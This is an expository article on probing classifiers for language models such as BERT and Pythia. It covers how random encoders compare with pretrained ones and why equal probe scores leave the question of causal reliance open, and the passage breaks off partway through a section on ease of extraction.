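# Decodability and use when pretrained and random encoders probe equally well

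## Probes, random encoders and what it means to rely on a property

BERT is a language model that Google released in 2018. It learned by predicting hidden words in text, and it computes a vector of 768 numbers for each word in a sentence. People can't tell what information these numbers carry by reading them, so researchers train a small classifier to predict a property of the word, such as its part of speech, from its vector. This method is called probing.

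In *Low-Complexity Probing via Finding Subnetworks*, Cao, Sanh and Rush (2021) trained a classifier to identify each word's part of speech from the vectors of pretrained BERT. It labelled 90.25% of words correctly. They then replaced the weights in BERT's layers with random ones, keeping only its learned input word vectors, and trained the classifier afresh. It scored 86.53%. When they also randomized the input vectors, so that nothing in BERT came from pretraining, it still scored 69.16%.

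The random layers have learned no grammar, yet a probe does about as well on them as on the pretrained ones, so the pretrained score of 90.25% is hard to interpret. It may reflect something BERT learned, or the information may already have been in the words. Neither explanation would show whether BERT relies on part of speech when it predicts a missing word, which is often what people running these experiments want to know.

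### The model and the probe

Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*, split a model into two functions, and their notation is convenient:

output = c(h(x))

Here x is the input, for instance a sentence. The encoder h turns x into an internal vector h(x), called the representation. The head c turns the representation into the model's output, for instance a guess at the missing word. The researcher chooses where to divide the model into encoder and head. BERT's base version has twelve layers, and a researcher studying the vectors after layer six counts the first six layers as the encoder and the last six as part of the head.

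A probe is a small classifier or regression g that a researcher trains to predict a chosen property z from frozen representations, meaning that the encoder's weights stay fixed while g learns. The probe's prediction is g(h(x)). The researcher fits g to separate labelled data after the model's own training is over, and can discard it afterwards. The probe is not part of the model, which makes its own predictions by applying c to h(x), without using g.

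An example from He, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Read Out*, brings out how much this matters. They studied Pythia, a family of language models with public checkpoints (saved copies) from many points in training. Their representation is the vector just before the output, so the head is a single matrix with one row w for each word in the vocabulary, and a word's score is the product h · w. After "The keys to the cabinet", the model ranks "are" above "is" whenever

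h · (w_are − w_is) > 0.

At training step 1,000, the one-billion-parameter Pythia incorrectly ranked "is" above "are". When He and colleagues applied the matrix from the end of training to the same vector, "are" ranked higher. A probe on the vector gives the same answer in both cases because the vector has not changed, but the model's output flips. Linear probes could recover whether the subject was singular or plural from Pythia's vectors before the model's own head ranked the correct verb first.

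Probes differ in strength. A linear probe multiplies the vector by a matrix of weights and picks the label with the highest total. A non-linear probe adds at least one layer between the vector and the labels, which lets it detect combinations of features. Suppose two features are independent, each on half the time, and a property is present exactly when one is on and the other is off. A linear probe does no better than chance at detecting the property, but a non-linear probe can get every case right.

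Researchers disagree about whether probes should be simple or complex. Belinkov (2021) describes both positions in *Probing Classifiers*, a critical review of the method. Hupkes and colleagues worried that a complex probe may infer features that the network does not use, while Pimentel and colleagues wanted the most complex probe available because it gives the best estimate of how much information is there. The choice can matter very little. In *Morphosyntactic Probing of Multilingual BERT Models*, Acs, Hamerlik and colleagues (2023) replaced their usual probe with linear probes and with larger non-linear ones, and average accuracy over 247 grammatical tasks changed by less than a quarter of a percentage point.

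Decodability is how well a probe of a stated kind predicts the property from the representation. Leaving out the kind of probe leads to overstatement. *Language Models as Models of Language* (2024) describes probing as giving an upper bound on the relevant information that a model could use, and Elazar and colleagues hold that a model cannot use information that a probe predicts only at chance accuracy. We can rely on these claims only if the probe is at least as powerful as the head. In the two-feature example, the linear probe fails completely, but a head with several layers could still use the property.

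A probe score should be held-out accuracy, meaning accuracy on examples the researcher did not use to train the probe. Holding out sentences may not be enough if the same words appear in both the training and test sets, so He and colleagues put nearly all prompts that share a noun or a pair of names in the same set.

The majority baseline is the accuracy of always giving the most frequent label. In Elazar and colleagues' data, a linear probe on BERT reached 92.34% on coarse part of speech and 93.53% on named entities (names of people, places and the like). The majority baseline is 31.76% for part of speech, but it is 86.09% for named entities because most words aren't part of a name. The probe therefore beats the baseline by about 61 points on part of speech and only about seven on named entities.

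### Two kinds of random encoder

The majority baseline ignores the input, so it is easy to beat. A random encoder is a harder baseline because it processes the same sentences as the pretrained model. Two versions of the random encoder are common, and they are not interchangeable.

A fully random encoder has the same architecture as the pretrained one, but all its weights are set at random and never trained. These include the word embeddings, which are the vectors that a network looks up for each word, or piece of a word, before its first layer. Comparing the two encoders keeps the architecture, the way the text is split into pieces, the sentences and the type of probe the same, while removing everything the pretrained encoder learned.

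A random encoder still gives the probe usable information. The embedding for "table" is random, but it is the same every time the word appears, so a probe trained on "table" with the label "noun" can label it again. Acs and colleagues found that their random networks behaved this way, since hiding the neighbouring words or shuffling the sentence changed the probe's accuracy by less than a point. The architecture can also contribute information. *Tool-Call Dependency Structure is Linearly Decodable in LLM Agent Residual Streams* (2026) probes Qwen3-32B, a far larger and more recent model than BERT, for which of an agent's actions depend on which earlier ones. With random weights, there was no signal at the embedding layer but some once deeper layers were included, which the paper attributes to the network's built-in encoding of position. A probe given only the positions of the actions, without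 any network, did better than the probe on the random network.

An embedding-preserving random encoder keeps the trained word embeddings and has random weights in the layers above them. *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020) builds one from ELMo, a predecessor of BERT, by keeping the trained embedding layer and replacing all the weights above it with random matrices. The network that scored 86.53% for Cao and colleagues is also of this type. They call it "reset encoder" because they use "encoder" only for the layers above the embeddings. As they point out, such a network has some information about words out of context but does not model context. It should therefore do comparatively well on properties that depend mainly on the word itself, such as part of speech.

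The choice between these two baselines can decide the result. On part of speech, the pretrained BERT beats the embedding-preserving version by under four points and the fully random version by 21. Anyone who reports that a random network does "about as well" as a trained one needs to specify whether the random network keeps the trained embeddings, because those embeddings are a large part of what training produces.

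Fully random encoders also differ in how they are made. He et al. use the model's own checkpoint from step 0, before training began. *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection* (2026) includes an experiment with freshly drawn weights, and cautions that the resulting network is not the released step-0 checkpoint of OLMo, the model under study. The step-0 checkpoint is the model's actual starting point, while fresh draws let a researcher make a hundred random encoders and see how much the score varies.

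### Three claims

With these terms in place, the question about BERT comes apart into three claims:

- (Decodability) A probe of a stated kind predicts the property from h(x) better than the majority baseline.
- (Training) Training made the property decodable, or more decodable than it would otherwise have been.
- (Reliance) The model's own output depends on the property as represented in h(x).

Reliance, or use, is the degree to which a model's output depends on a property as it is represented inside the network. A model could put verbs after plural nouns in the right form without using the particular representation of plurality that a probe found at layer six.

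These claims are easy to confuse. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) calls the general mistake "estimand/claim mismatch", meaning that the quantity a researcher measured is not the one the conclusion is about. Its example is reporting the linear decodability of a concept as evidence that the network computes it. *Representation in large language models* (2025) discusses a similar distinction from philosophy. For a pattern of activations to count as a representation, Harding requires that it carry information about something (the information criterion) and that the system use this information to perform its task (the use criterion). The first criterion corresponds roughly to decodability and the second to reliance. Neither depends on whether training put the information there.

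Random encoders bear on the training claim. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* turns the comparison into a statistical test. Draw B random versions of the network, train a probe on each, and compute

p = (1 + number of random versions that score at least as high as the pretrained model) / (B + 1).

A small p means that random weights rarely produce a score like the pretrained one. With 20 random versions, the smallest possible p is 1/21, or about 0.048. A layer that fails the test may still carry the property. Failure can weaken the claim that training made the property decodable, but it doesn't show that the property is absent. When some of BERT's layers failed the test for part of speech, the paper warned against concluding that those layers lack the information, because much of it is present in the embeddings and survives a pass through random layers.

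Acs and colleagues decline to use random networks as baselines because probes trained on them exploit little more than word identity and may therefore mislead. This is a good reason not to treat equal scores as a sign of equal representations, but a weaker reason to drop the baseline, since anyone making the training claim ought to know how well a probe can do with word identity alone.

Comparing a pretrained encoder with a random one cannot test whether the model relies on a property. The comparison is between g(h(x)) for a trained h and g(h(x)) for a random h, and neither involves the head c. If we replaced the pretrained model's head with one that ignored the representation and always produced the word "the", reliance would fall to zero, but the probe results would not change.

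### From correlation to causation

Belinkov counts this gap among the main limitations of probing. Researchers train the model on its original task, then use it only to generate representations for the probe, which is scored without reference to that task. A high score therefore shows that the representation correlates with the property, but not whether the model uses the property to make its predictions. Belinkov notes that early probing work largely assumed that it does.

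The studies he reviews reach different conclusions. Lovering and colleagues found that the easier a property is to extract, the more a model's predictions tend to agree with it. Giulianelli and colleagues used a probe for singular and plural to adjust a language model's representations, saw the model improve on sentences that test agreement, and concluded that probes can identify features a model uses. Elazar and colleagues concluded from their own interventions that probes do not always identify such features. These last two conclusions are compatible, because probes can find both features that the model uses and features that it does not. The probe score alone does not show which kind a probe has found.

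To sort them, a researcher has to intervene on the model. *A Primer in BERTology* (2020), a survey of research on BERT, recommends this as an alternative to further probing, to find out what the model "actually relies on at inference time". A causal test alters a representation, runs the head c on the altered version, and measures the change in the output. Because the test includes c, its result can be evidence about reliance. It is not evidence about the training claim, since a model may well rely on information that was already present in its input.

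Causal tests take three main forms. In removal, the researcher alters h(x) until a probe of a stated kind can no longer predict the property from it, then compares the head's output on the altered vector with c(h(x)), its output on the original.

A counterfactual intervention changes the value of the represented property, for example from singular to plural. Some researchers edit the vector directly. Others edit the sentence and see how the representation changes, as in *Naturalistic Causal Probing for Morpho-Syntax* (2022), where one such edit makes the Spanish noun "programador" feminine.

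Ablation switches off chosen units, features or components of the network, or replaces their activity with an average. Unlike removal, which starts from a property, ablation starts from a part of the network.

Any of these can harm the output just by disturbing the vector, regardless of which property is targeted. In *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers*, Sharma, Dawes and Raval (2026) therefore delete the directions that a probe has picked out and, in a separate run, the same number of randomly chosen directions. If the random deletion does as much harm as the targeted one, the harm is not evidence that the model relied on the property.

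## How close random encoders come to pretrained ones on probes

In 2018 two groups of researchers ran the same probes on trained and untrained encoders, and both found that the untrained ones did far better than chance. One group kept trained word embeddings in its untrained encoders, while the other randomized the embeddings too. The second group also varied the number of labelled examples used to train the probe, which affected the results a great deal.

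### Untrained sentence encoders

In *What you can cram into a single vector*, Conneau, Kruszewski and colleagues (2018) studied encoders that turn a whole sentence into one vector. They wrote ten probing tasks. Some test for surface features, such as which of 1,000 words the sentence contains, and others test for grammar, such as the tense of the main verb. In one of the hardest tasks, they replaced a noun or verb in some sentences, and the probe had to identify the altered ones. Each task had 100,000 training sentences.

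Conneau and colleagues used a bidirectional LSTM as one of their encoders. This network reads a sentence word by word in both directions, updating a vector as it goes. For each coordinate of the vector, the encoder keeps the largest value reached anywhere in the sentence. Its input was pretrained fastText word embeddings. They trained copies of the encoder on several tasks, including English-to-French translation, and left one copy with random weights, which makes that copy an embedding-preserving random encoder.

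The table gives accuracy in percent. The probe is non-linear except in the last row, where it is linear.

| Property | Majority baseline | Average of the word embeddings | Untrained LSTM | LSTM trained on translation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tense of the main verb | 50.0 | 89.1 | 89.2 | 89.5 |
| Number of the subject | 50.0 | 82.1 | 85.8 | 90.3 |
| Sequence of main phrases | 5.0 | 68.1 | 71.8 | 81.9 |
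| Whether a word was swapped | 50.0 | 54.2 | 73.3 | 73.2 |
| Which of 1,000 words is present | 0.5 | 91.6 | 88.8 | 58.3 |

On the tense task, a probe can do well from the average of the word embeddings alone, so neither random nor trained encoder layers add much. Word embeddings encode tense, and in 95.2% of the test sentences the main verb's tense is also the most common tense in the sentence. The probe could not memorize verbs, because no form of a main verb appeared in both the training and test sentences.

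On the swapped-word task, averaged embeddings barely beat chance, but the untrained LSTM reaches 73.3%, and training adds nothing. Conneau and colleagues attribute this to biases in the architecture, though they could not say which ones. When they compared the untrained encoder with people on some of the same sentences, its probe labelled 83% of them as altered, although only about half were, and they could see no clear reason for its mistakes. It would be rash to conclude from the 73.3% that a random network can tell whether a sentence makes sense.

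Not all untrained architectures do this well. Conneau and colleagues also tested a convolutional network, which combines each word with its neighbours through a stack of filters. It scored 47.5% on the sequence of main phrases without training and 77.6% after training on translation.

### The amount of probe training data

The trained embeddings could explain much of this. Zhang and Bowman (2018), in *Language Modeling Teaches You More Syntax than Translation Does*, removed them by using fully random LSTMs, with weights drawn uniformly between −0.1 and 0.1. They used a non-linear probe to compare these with LSTMs trained on translation, language modelling and other tasks.

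For each word in a corpus of newspaper text, the probe predicted the part of speech, from 45 possible tags, and the supertag, from 1,327. A supertag is a much finer label that describes how a word combines with its neighbours. For example, the supertag for "running" in "she was running the office" marks it as a verb that takes an object on its right.

Zhang and Bowman trained the probe on 100%, 10% and 1% of the labelled sentences. The table compares one of their two random networks with their best trained model, a bidirectional language model, using the better LSTM layer in each case. The lookup column is a baseline that uses no network and gives each word the tag it had most often in the training data.

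| Share of probe training data | Part of speech: random | Part of speech: trained | Part of speech: lookup | Supertag: random | Supertag: trained | Supertag: lookup |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 93.7 | 96.9 | 89.9 | 85.4 | 93.1 | 71.6 |
| 10% | 90.5 | 96.1 | 88.6 | 77.0 | 90.1 | 68.3 |
| 1% | 74.5 | 94.8 | 81.8 | 60.9 | 83.9 | 62.3 |

When the probe is trained on all the labelled data, the random network is about three points behind the pretrained one on part of speech. With 1% of the data, it is 20 points behind and does worse than the lookup. The encoders are the same in every row, so how close a random encoder comes to a trained one depends on how many labelled examples the probe had.

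Zhang and Bowman suspected that the probe was memorizing which combinations of words go with which tags. A random LSTM mixes each word's vector with those of its neighbours, so a probe with enough training examples could do this. To check whether the vectors contain the necessary information, they trained another probe to name a neighbouring word from the vector at a given position. This probe was more accurate with the untrained LSTMs than with any trained one.

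This is good evidence that training made the tags more decodable. The trained encoders preserve less about which words are nearby, yet probes on them predict the tags better, so their advantage can't come from a better record of the neighbouring words. The collapse at 1% is what we would expect if memorized combinations accounted for the random encoder's 93.7%, though the experiment doesn't prove that they do.

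Zhang and Bowman also found that probes predicted part of speech better from the first LSTM layer than from the second in almost all of their models, including the untrained ones. The architecture produces this pattern without any training, so finding it in a trained network does not show that training put part of speech in the lower layer.

### A test against a hundred random networks

Zhang and Bowman drew two random networks, and their scores happened to agree closely, but a formal test needs more draws. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (December 2025) is named after a 2009 study in which researchers put a dead salmon in an MRI scanner, showed it photographs of people, and found brain regions that seemed to predict the emotions in the pictures. The paper collects similar false discoveries in neural network research, including interpretable-looking features that sparse autoencoders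 (a method for splitting a network's activity into features) find in random transformers.

The remedy it proposes for probing is the p-value introduced earlier, which depends on how many of B random versions score at least as high as the pretrained model. If the pretrained network were just another random draw, its score would be equally likely to take any place in the ranking of all B + 1 networks, so p would be 0.05 or less at most 5% of the time, for any B. The experiments use B = 100, so a layer passes at the 0.05 level only if no more than four random versions match or beat it, and the smallest possible p is 1/101, or about 0.0099.

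The sentiment experiment uses 1,000 sentences from film reviews. For each layer of BERT, the researchers average the vectors of all the words in a sentence and train a linear probe to tell positive from negative. They train and test it ten times, each time holding out a different tenth of the sentences. Then they do the same for a hundred random versions of BERT. These are presumably fully random encoders, since the paper calls them "random reinitializations of the model" and doesn't mention keeping the pretrained embeddings.

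Every pretrained layer beat random guessing by a wide margin, but no layer was distinguishable from the random versions. A researcher who had compared the probe only with guessing would have reported that BERT represents sentiment at every layer, and could have reported the same about a network never trained on English. However, the pretrained model's advantage over the random versions tends to grow in the later layers, so those layers may have a real advantage that was too small for this test to detect.

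For part of speech, the researchers trained one probe per layer on 500 sentences, again with a hundred reinitializations of BERT. The pretrained model scored best in its middle layers, and only those layers scored significantly above the random versions. Even there, the effect was much smaller relative to the random networks than to the majority baseline.

The last experiment tests whether Pythia-160m, a small Pythia model, represents where places are. The researchers give the model place names, average the vectors over each name, and use a linear regression to predict latitude and longitude. They score the regression by R², which is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for predictions no better than always guessing the average location. This time they compare the model with embedding-preserving random encoders, which keep the trained embeddings and randomize the layers above them.

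A probe for geography gets an R² of about 0.45 from Pythia's raw embeddings. Random layers lower this to about 0.38 by the last layer. The trained layers do somewhat better than the random ones, and by the end of the network the difference is about 25 times the spread among the random versions. Even a modest difference in R² could produce a ratio this large, because the hundred random networks share the same embeddings and may well score very much alike. Pythia's embeddings contain a good deal of geography, and its trained layers make that information somewhat easier to read than random layers would.

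The choice of random encoder changes what these results mean. The BERT experiments test whether any part of pretraining, including the embeddings, made the property more decodable, while the Pythia experiment measures what the trained layers add to the embeddings. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* suggests several further comparisons, such as randomizing a single block of layers, using a partly trained checkpoint, or rotating the representation at random, and notes that each tests something different. Some of them suit other methods better than probing. For example, a random rotation makes no difference to an ordinary linear probe, because the probe can rotate its weights to match.

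### Why random layers preserve so much

It may still seem strange that a network with random weights should expose anything. Some linear algebra makes it less so. Take a vector x and a linear probe that scores it as v · x. Now pass x through a random layer that multiplies it by a square matrix W. A random matrix of this kind is almost certain to have an inverse, so a new probe with weights v′ = (W⁻¹)ᵀv gives exactly the same score:

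v′ · (Wx) = v · x.

The random layer has scrambled the coordinates but kept all the information the probe could use. Real networks also apply non-linear functions and mix words together, which loses some of that information, as in the fall from 0.45 to 0.38 in Pythia. After a loss of that size, the probe can still recover most of the property.

The information a random encoder can preserve depends on its embeddings. Trained embeddings may already carry the property, as with tense in fastText and location in Pythia. Random embeddings carry only the identity of the word, so the probe has to memorize the labels. A linear probe can fit any labelling of n words if their vectors are linearly independent, which is nearly always true of random vectors when n is no larger than the number of dimensions. For larger vocabularies, a linear probe may get only the common words right.

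Random layers can also improve probe accuracy. In Zhang and Bowman's experiment with all the data, the untrained LSTM beat the word lookup by almost 14 points on supertags. The lookup uses one word at a time, while the LSTM's vector also contains traces of the surrounding words. Engineers have long used this property in reservoir computing, where they fix a random recurrent network and train only the classifier that reads from it. Its applications include speech recognition and language modelling.

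### Memorization in the test data

If probes on random encoders succeed by memorizing words, their accuracy depends heavily on how many test items they could have memorized. *Implications of Annotation Artifacts in Edge Probing Test Datasets* (Ray Choudhury and Kalra, 2023) examines this in 17 datasets covering ten tasks. In edge probing, the probe receives the vectors for one or two stretches of a sentence, such as "Barack Obama" and "he", and predicts a label, such as whether they refer to the same person.

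They defined a simple rule that applies when a test item also occurs in the training data, always with the same label, and gives the item that label. By their count, this rule correctly classifies 89.7% of the items in one part-of-speech dataset and 70.5% in one named-entity dataset, but only about 3% in a dataset of relations between nouns.

They then trained linear and non-linear probes on BERT, on the similar model RoBERTa, and on fully random versions of both. To find out whether the probes had learned the rule, they removed every test item that the rule gets right and measured how far accuracy fell. Accuracy fell further for the random encoders in 11 of the 17 datasets, and more than twice as far in eight of those. On the part-of-speech dataset, the linear probe lost 15.5% of its accuracy on pretrained BERT and 59.2% on random BERT.

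The probes on random encoders relied on memorized items more than the probes on pretrained encoders did. The experiment never runs BERT's own head, so we can't infer from it what BERT itself relies on.

Ray Choudhury and Kalra also conclude that biased datasets largely explain why random and pretrained encoders so often score alike. Their results only partly support this. The table shows the linear probe's scores on BERT for four of the datasets. They report the scores after filtering, and the scores before filtering are calculated from the percentage drops.

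| Dataset | Before: pretrained | Before: random | After: pretrained | After: random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech (English Web Treebank) | 94.4 | 63.5 | 79.7 | 25.9 |
| Named entities (OntoNotes) | 92.9 | 50.7 | 88.0 | 35.8 |
| Whether two words are grammatically linked (Penn Treebank) | 68.9 | 66.3 | 64.5 | 63.1 |
| Difficult pronouns | 50.6 | 50.2 | 48.4 | 49.7 |

Filtering widens the gap between pretrained and random encoders where it was already large, but scores that were close stay close. The near-ties that prompted the study came mostly from ELMo in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, where the random encoder kept its trained embeddings. Fully random encoders are easier to beat, which probably explains some of the difference that Ray Choudhury and Kalra found.

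It is also unclear exactly which words the filter removed. Ray Choudhury and Kalra report that the rule gets 97% of the words in the Penn Treebank's part-of-speech data right. But Zhang and Bowman got only 89.9% right when they gave each word in that corpus its most frequent tag, and a rule restricted to words with a single tag shouldn't do better. Differences in vocabulary may explain some of the gap. Or the filter may have removed every word that had occurred in training with its correct tag, even if it had also occurred with others. Memory would then give either no answer or a wrong one for the remaining words, and a random encoder would be bound to do badly on them.

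### Control tasks and description length

Other researchers have kept the same test data but changed what they measure. Hewitt and Liang proposed control tasks in 2019. To build one for part of speech, a researcher assigns each word in the vocabulary a random tag, which it keeps in every sentence. "Dog" might always count as an adverb, for example. These labels have nothing to do with grammar, so a probe can learn them only by memorizing words.

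Probe selectivity is accuracy on the real property minus accuracy on these arbitrary labels. Suppose probes on two encoders both score 94% on the real tags, but one scores 90% on the arbitrary tags and the other 60%. Their selectivities are 4 and 34 points. The low-selectivity probe would have done nearly as well on any labelling of the words, so its 94% is weak evidence of grammar in the encoder.

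We should expect low selectivity from a fully random encoder because its word vectors are unrelated to grammar, which makes the real tags almost as arbitrary as the invented ones. In a pretrained encoder, words with the same part of speech tend to have similar vectors, which makes the real tags easier to learn. Selectivity also depends on the probe. Ray Choudhury and Kalra used probes with at most one hidden layer partly because, they report, Hewitt and Liang found that simpler probes were more selective.

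Minimum description length probing asks how many bits it takes to communicate the labels. Imagine a sender who has the vectors and the labels, and a receiver who has only the vectors. If a probe assigns the correct label a probability P, sending that label costs −log₂ P bits. That is one bit when P is 0.5 and about 0.15 bits when P is 0.9. The total also has to include the cost of the probe, since otherwise a probe that had memorized every label would let the sender transmit them for free:

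description length = −Σ log₂ P(label | vector) + cost of describing the probe.

One way to account for the second component of the description length is to send the labels in batches. After each batch, the sender and receiver retrain the probe on everything sent so far and use it to encode the next batch. The description is short if the probe learns quickly from few examples. Two encoders can therefore reach the same final accuracy with very different description lengths. For Zhang and Bowman's part-of-speech scores, a measure that covers the whole range from 1% to 100% of the data would reflect the 20-point gap that doesn't appear in the final scores.

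The results for ELMo show the same thing. On four of seven tasks, a probe on ELMo was not significantly more accurate than one on its random counterpart, but ELMo's description lengths were much shorter.

Ray Choudhury and Kalra doubt that measuring description length adds much when datasets are large. For a simple probe with p weights and n examples, the description length of the probe is roughly (p/2) log n. Both encoders produce vectors of the same size, so p and n are the same for both, and this term cancels when we compare them. The comparison then depends only on how well the probe fits the labels, which an ordinary probe also measures.

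This is a reasonable point about large datasets, and they don't claim it for small ones. But the remaining term is a sum of log probabilities, so a probe that assigns low probability to its correct answers has a longer description than one that assigns them high probability, even if the two are equally accurate. The formula is also an approximation for large n, and trained and random encoders differ most when n is small.

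### Interpreting the gap

When a pretrained encoder beats a random one by more than chance variation, training has made the property easier to decode with that kind of probe and that amount of labelled data. For Pythia, a linear regression can recover a place's location from the last layer better than it could if the layers had stayed random. This comparison doesn't test whether Pythia uses the location to predict the next word.

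A pretrained model may use a property even when the gap between its probe score and a random encoder's is zero. For example, a film review contains words like "dreadful", and a random encoder preserves their identity well enough for a probe to find them. Pretrained BERT may depend heavily on those words when it fills in a missing adjective, but the probe scores would still be equal because the information was already in the input.

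Training can lower an encoder's probe scores while improving its performance on other tasks. Conneau and colleagues trained one copy of their LSTM to judge whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it, or does neither. This copy scored lower than the untrained one on all ten probing tasks. On eleven applied tasks, such as classifying reviews and judging whether two sentences mean the same thing, it did better on ten and tied on the eleventh.

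## Why equal probe scores leave reliance open

A probe never uses a model's head, so two models that share an encoder get the same probe score for every property, even if only one of them relies on that property. A causal test can tell two such models apart, but correlations in the data can make its results misleading. A representation of two numbers is enough to show both points.

### Two heads on one representation

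Let z record whether the subject of a sentence is plural (+1) or singular (−1), and let s record the same for the noun closest to the verb. In "The keys to the cabinet", z = +1 and s = −1. Two models share an encoder whose representation is h = (z, s), so a linear probe for z scores 100% on both. They differ in their heads:

head A: 2z + 0.5s

head B: 2s

Each head predicts a plural verb if its total, the logit, is positive, and a singular verb if it is negative. Head A's verb always agrees with the subject because 0.5s is too small to outweigh 2z. Head B gives z no weight, and its verb always agrees with the nearest noun.

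Suppose a researcher writes the test sentences so that z and s are independent, with singular and plural equally common. Removing z replaces it with its average, 0, and leaves (0, s). Head A's logit becomes 0.5s, so A follows the nearest noun, and its prediction flips in the 50% of sentences where the two nouns differ in number. Head B's logit is still 2s, and none of its predictions flip. The removal correctly shows that A relies on z and B does not.

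### When another cue is correlated with the property

In ordinary text the two nouns usually match. Suppose they match 90% of the time. A linear probe could then predict z from s alone with 90% accuracy, so deleting the first coordinate would no longer remove all the information about z. The researcher would also have to remove the part of s that varies with z.

*LEACE* (2023) derives the smallest edit that does this and proves that the edit must reduce every coordinate's covariance with the property to zero. Here the covariance of z and s is 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8 and the variance of z is 1, so the edit subtracts 0.8z from s, and the representation becomes (0, s − 0.8z).

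| z | s | Share of sentences | s − 0.8z | A before | A after | B before | B after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| +1 | +1 | 45% | 0.2 | 2.5 | 0.1 | 2 | 0.4 |
| −1 | −1 | 45% | −0.2 | −2.5 | −0.1 | −2 | −0.4 |
| +1 | −1 | 5% | −1.8 | 1.5 | −0.9 | −2 | −3.6 |
| −1 | +1 | 5% | 1.8 | −1.5 | 0.9 | 2 | 3.6 |

Head A has the same weights as before and relies on z just as much, but only 10% of its predictions now flip. In the other 90%, what remains of s gives the same answer, so A's reliance on z doesn't show. The researcher could reveal it by testing only sentences in which the nouns differ, where all of A's predictions flip.

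None of head B's predictions flip, but its logit shrinks from 2 to 0.4 in size on 90% of the sentences. After a sigmoid, B's confidence in those sentences falls from 88% to 60%. It falls because the edit changed s, which B uses. A researcher who measured confidence might wrongly conclude that B relies on z, the number of the subject.

The result therefore depends on the output measure. The average change in the logit is 2.4 for A and 1.6 for B, so B appears to rely on z two-thirds as much as A does, although A follows z and B ignores it. Counting flipped predictions gives the right answer about B but can give the wrong one for other heads. For example, a third head that computes 2s + 1 makes the same predictions as B and also ignores z, but when both nouns are singular, removal moves its logit from −1 to 0.6, so 45% of its predictions flip.

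The removal is also incomplete. The fourth column of the table has a different value in each row, so a non-linear probe can still recover z perfectly. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) makes the general point that linear removal does not make a representation independent of the property. The linear guarantee is limited too. A linear probe trained in the usual way gives the edited coordinate no weight, because its average is zero for both values of z, yet the sign of that coordinate matches z in 90% of sentences. The proof in *LEACE* covers linear predictors scored by convex losses, such as the cross-entropy loss that researchers normally train probes with, but it does not cover accuracy, which is not convex.

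Kumar, Tan and Sharma (2022), in *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection*, describe a similar failure in a different removal method, which trains a linear probe and deletes the direction it finds. Their example is a classifier that predicts profession and ignores gender, with one coordinate for each. They prove that, under certain correlations, a probe for gender will put weight on the profession coordinate even when the gender coordinate alone would give perfect accuracy. Deleting the probe's direction then mixes the two coordinates, and the classifier starts making mistakes that depend on gender. The drop in accuracy is therefore not evidence that the classifier used gender before the deletion.

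Correlated cues like these are common. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey, gives the example of word frequency, which correlates with part of speech.

### A probe of unlimited power

A more powerful probe does not help. Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, treat probing as an estimate of mutual information, which is the amount by which seeing the representation reduces uncertainty about the property:

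I(z; h(x)) = H(z) − H(z | h(x)).

H(z) is the uncertainty about z in bits, and H(z | h(x)) is the uncertainty that remains once we know the representation. In the two-head example, H(z) is 1 bit and H(z | h(x)) is 0, so the mutual information is 1 bit. It is still 1 bit after the linear removal from correlated data, because the four edited values are all different and so still determine z.

Their argument starts from the data-processing inequality, a standard theorem on which no function of x can carry more information about z than x itself does. An encoder is a function of the sentence, so

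I(z; h(x)) ≤ I(z; x).

Now suppose the encoder never gives two sentences the same representation. It then has an inverse, which turns the representation back into the sentence. Applying the inverse is also processing, so it can't add information either:

I(z; x) = I(z; h⁻¹(h(x))) ≤ I(z; h(x)).

The two quantities must be equal. The representation contains exactly as much information about the property as the sentence did.

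This argument applies to any invertible encoder, trained or not, and Pimentel and colleagues assumed BERT to be invertible. *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* (Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues, 2025) proves something close to invertibility for decoder-only transformers, the left-to-right architecture of most current language models. The theorem does not cover BERT, which reads in both directions. In the proof, the distance between the representations of two sentences is a kind of smooth function of the network's weights that is either zero for all weights or zero only on a set where randomly drawn weights have probability zero of landing. For any two different sentences, one can construct weights that give them different representations, which rules out the first possibility. The paper also shows that gradient descent almost surely never moves the weights into that set,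 so the result holds for trained networks as well as random ones.

The theorem applies to exact real numbers, but computers use rounded ones. Nikolaou and colleagues ran billions of comparisons on six language models and found no two inputs with the same representation. *Transformer Injectivity & Geometric Robustness* (2025) also found no shared representations in LLaMA-3 or Qwen models, even with activations rounded to 8 bits. However, the representations of the input pairs that were hardest to tell apart moved closer together as the text got longer or the rounding got coarser.

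Nikolaou and colleagues also built an algorithm that recovers the exact input from the vectors at one layer. It works from left to right, trying words from the vocabulary until one reproduces the observed vector. A probe could run this algorithm and pass the recovered sentence to a good parser. The probe would score as well on a random network as on a trained one, because its score would measure the parser's accuracy. Pimentel and colleagues conclude that a perfect probe provides insight into language but not into the representation.

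Mutual information between a model's outputs and a concept doesn't show whether the model relies on the concept either. *LEACE* notes that what it means for a model to "use" a concept is often vague, and proposes that a necessary condition is for the model's outputs to carry information about the concept. In the correlated data, head B meets this condition without using z. Its predictions match z 90% of the time, so they carry 0.53 bits of information about z, out of a possible 1 bit.

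### Ease of extraction

One could object that real probes are imperfect, so it matters how easily a limited probe can extract the property. Pimentel and colleagues accept that BERT may make syntax easier to extract, and their results show that limited probes don't behave as the theory says ideal ones would. They compared BERT with fastText word embeddings on part of speech in eleven languages. In theory, BERT can't contain less information about part of speech than fastText, because one could recover the word from BERT's vector and look up its fastText embedding. But the estimate for BERT was higher in only five languages, and in Turkish it was 0.13 bits lower. They attribute the lower estimates to the difficulty of learning from a finite training set.

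Pimentel and Cotterell (2021), in *A Bayesian Framework for Information-Theoretic Probing*, turn ease of extraction into a quantity by limiting the data instead of the probe:

information after N examples = H_N(z) − H_N(z | h(x)).

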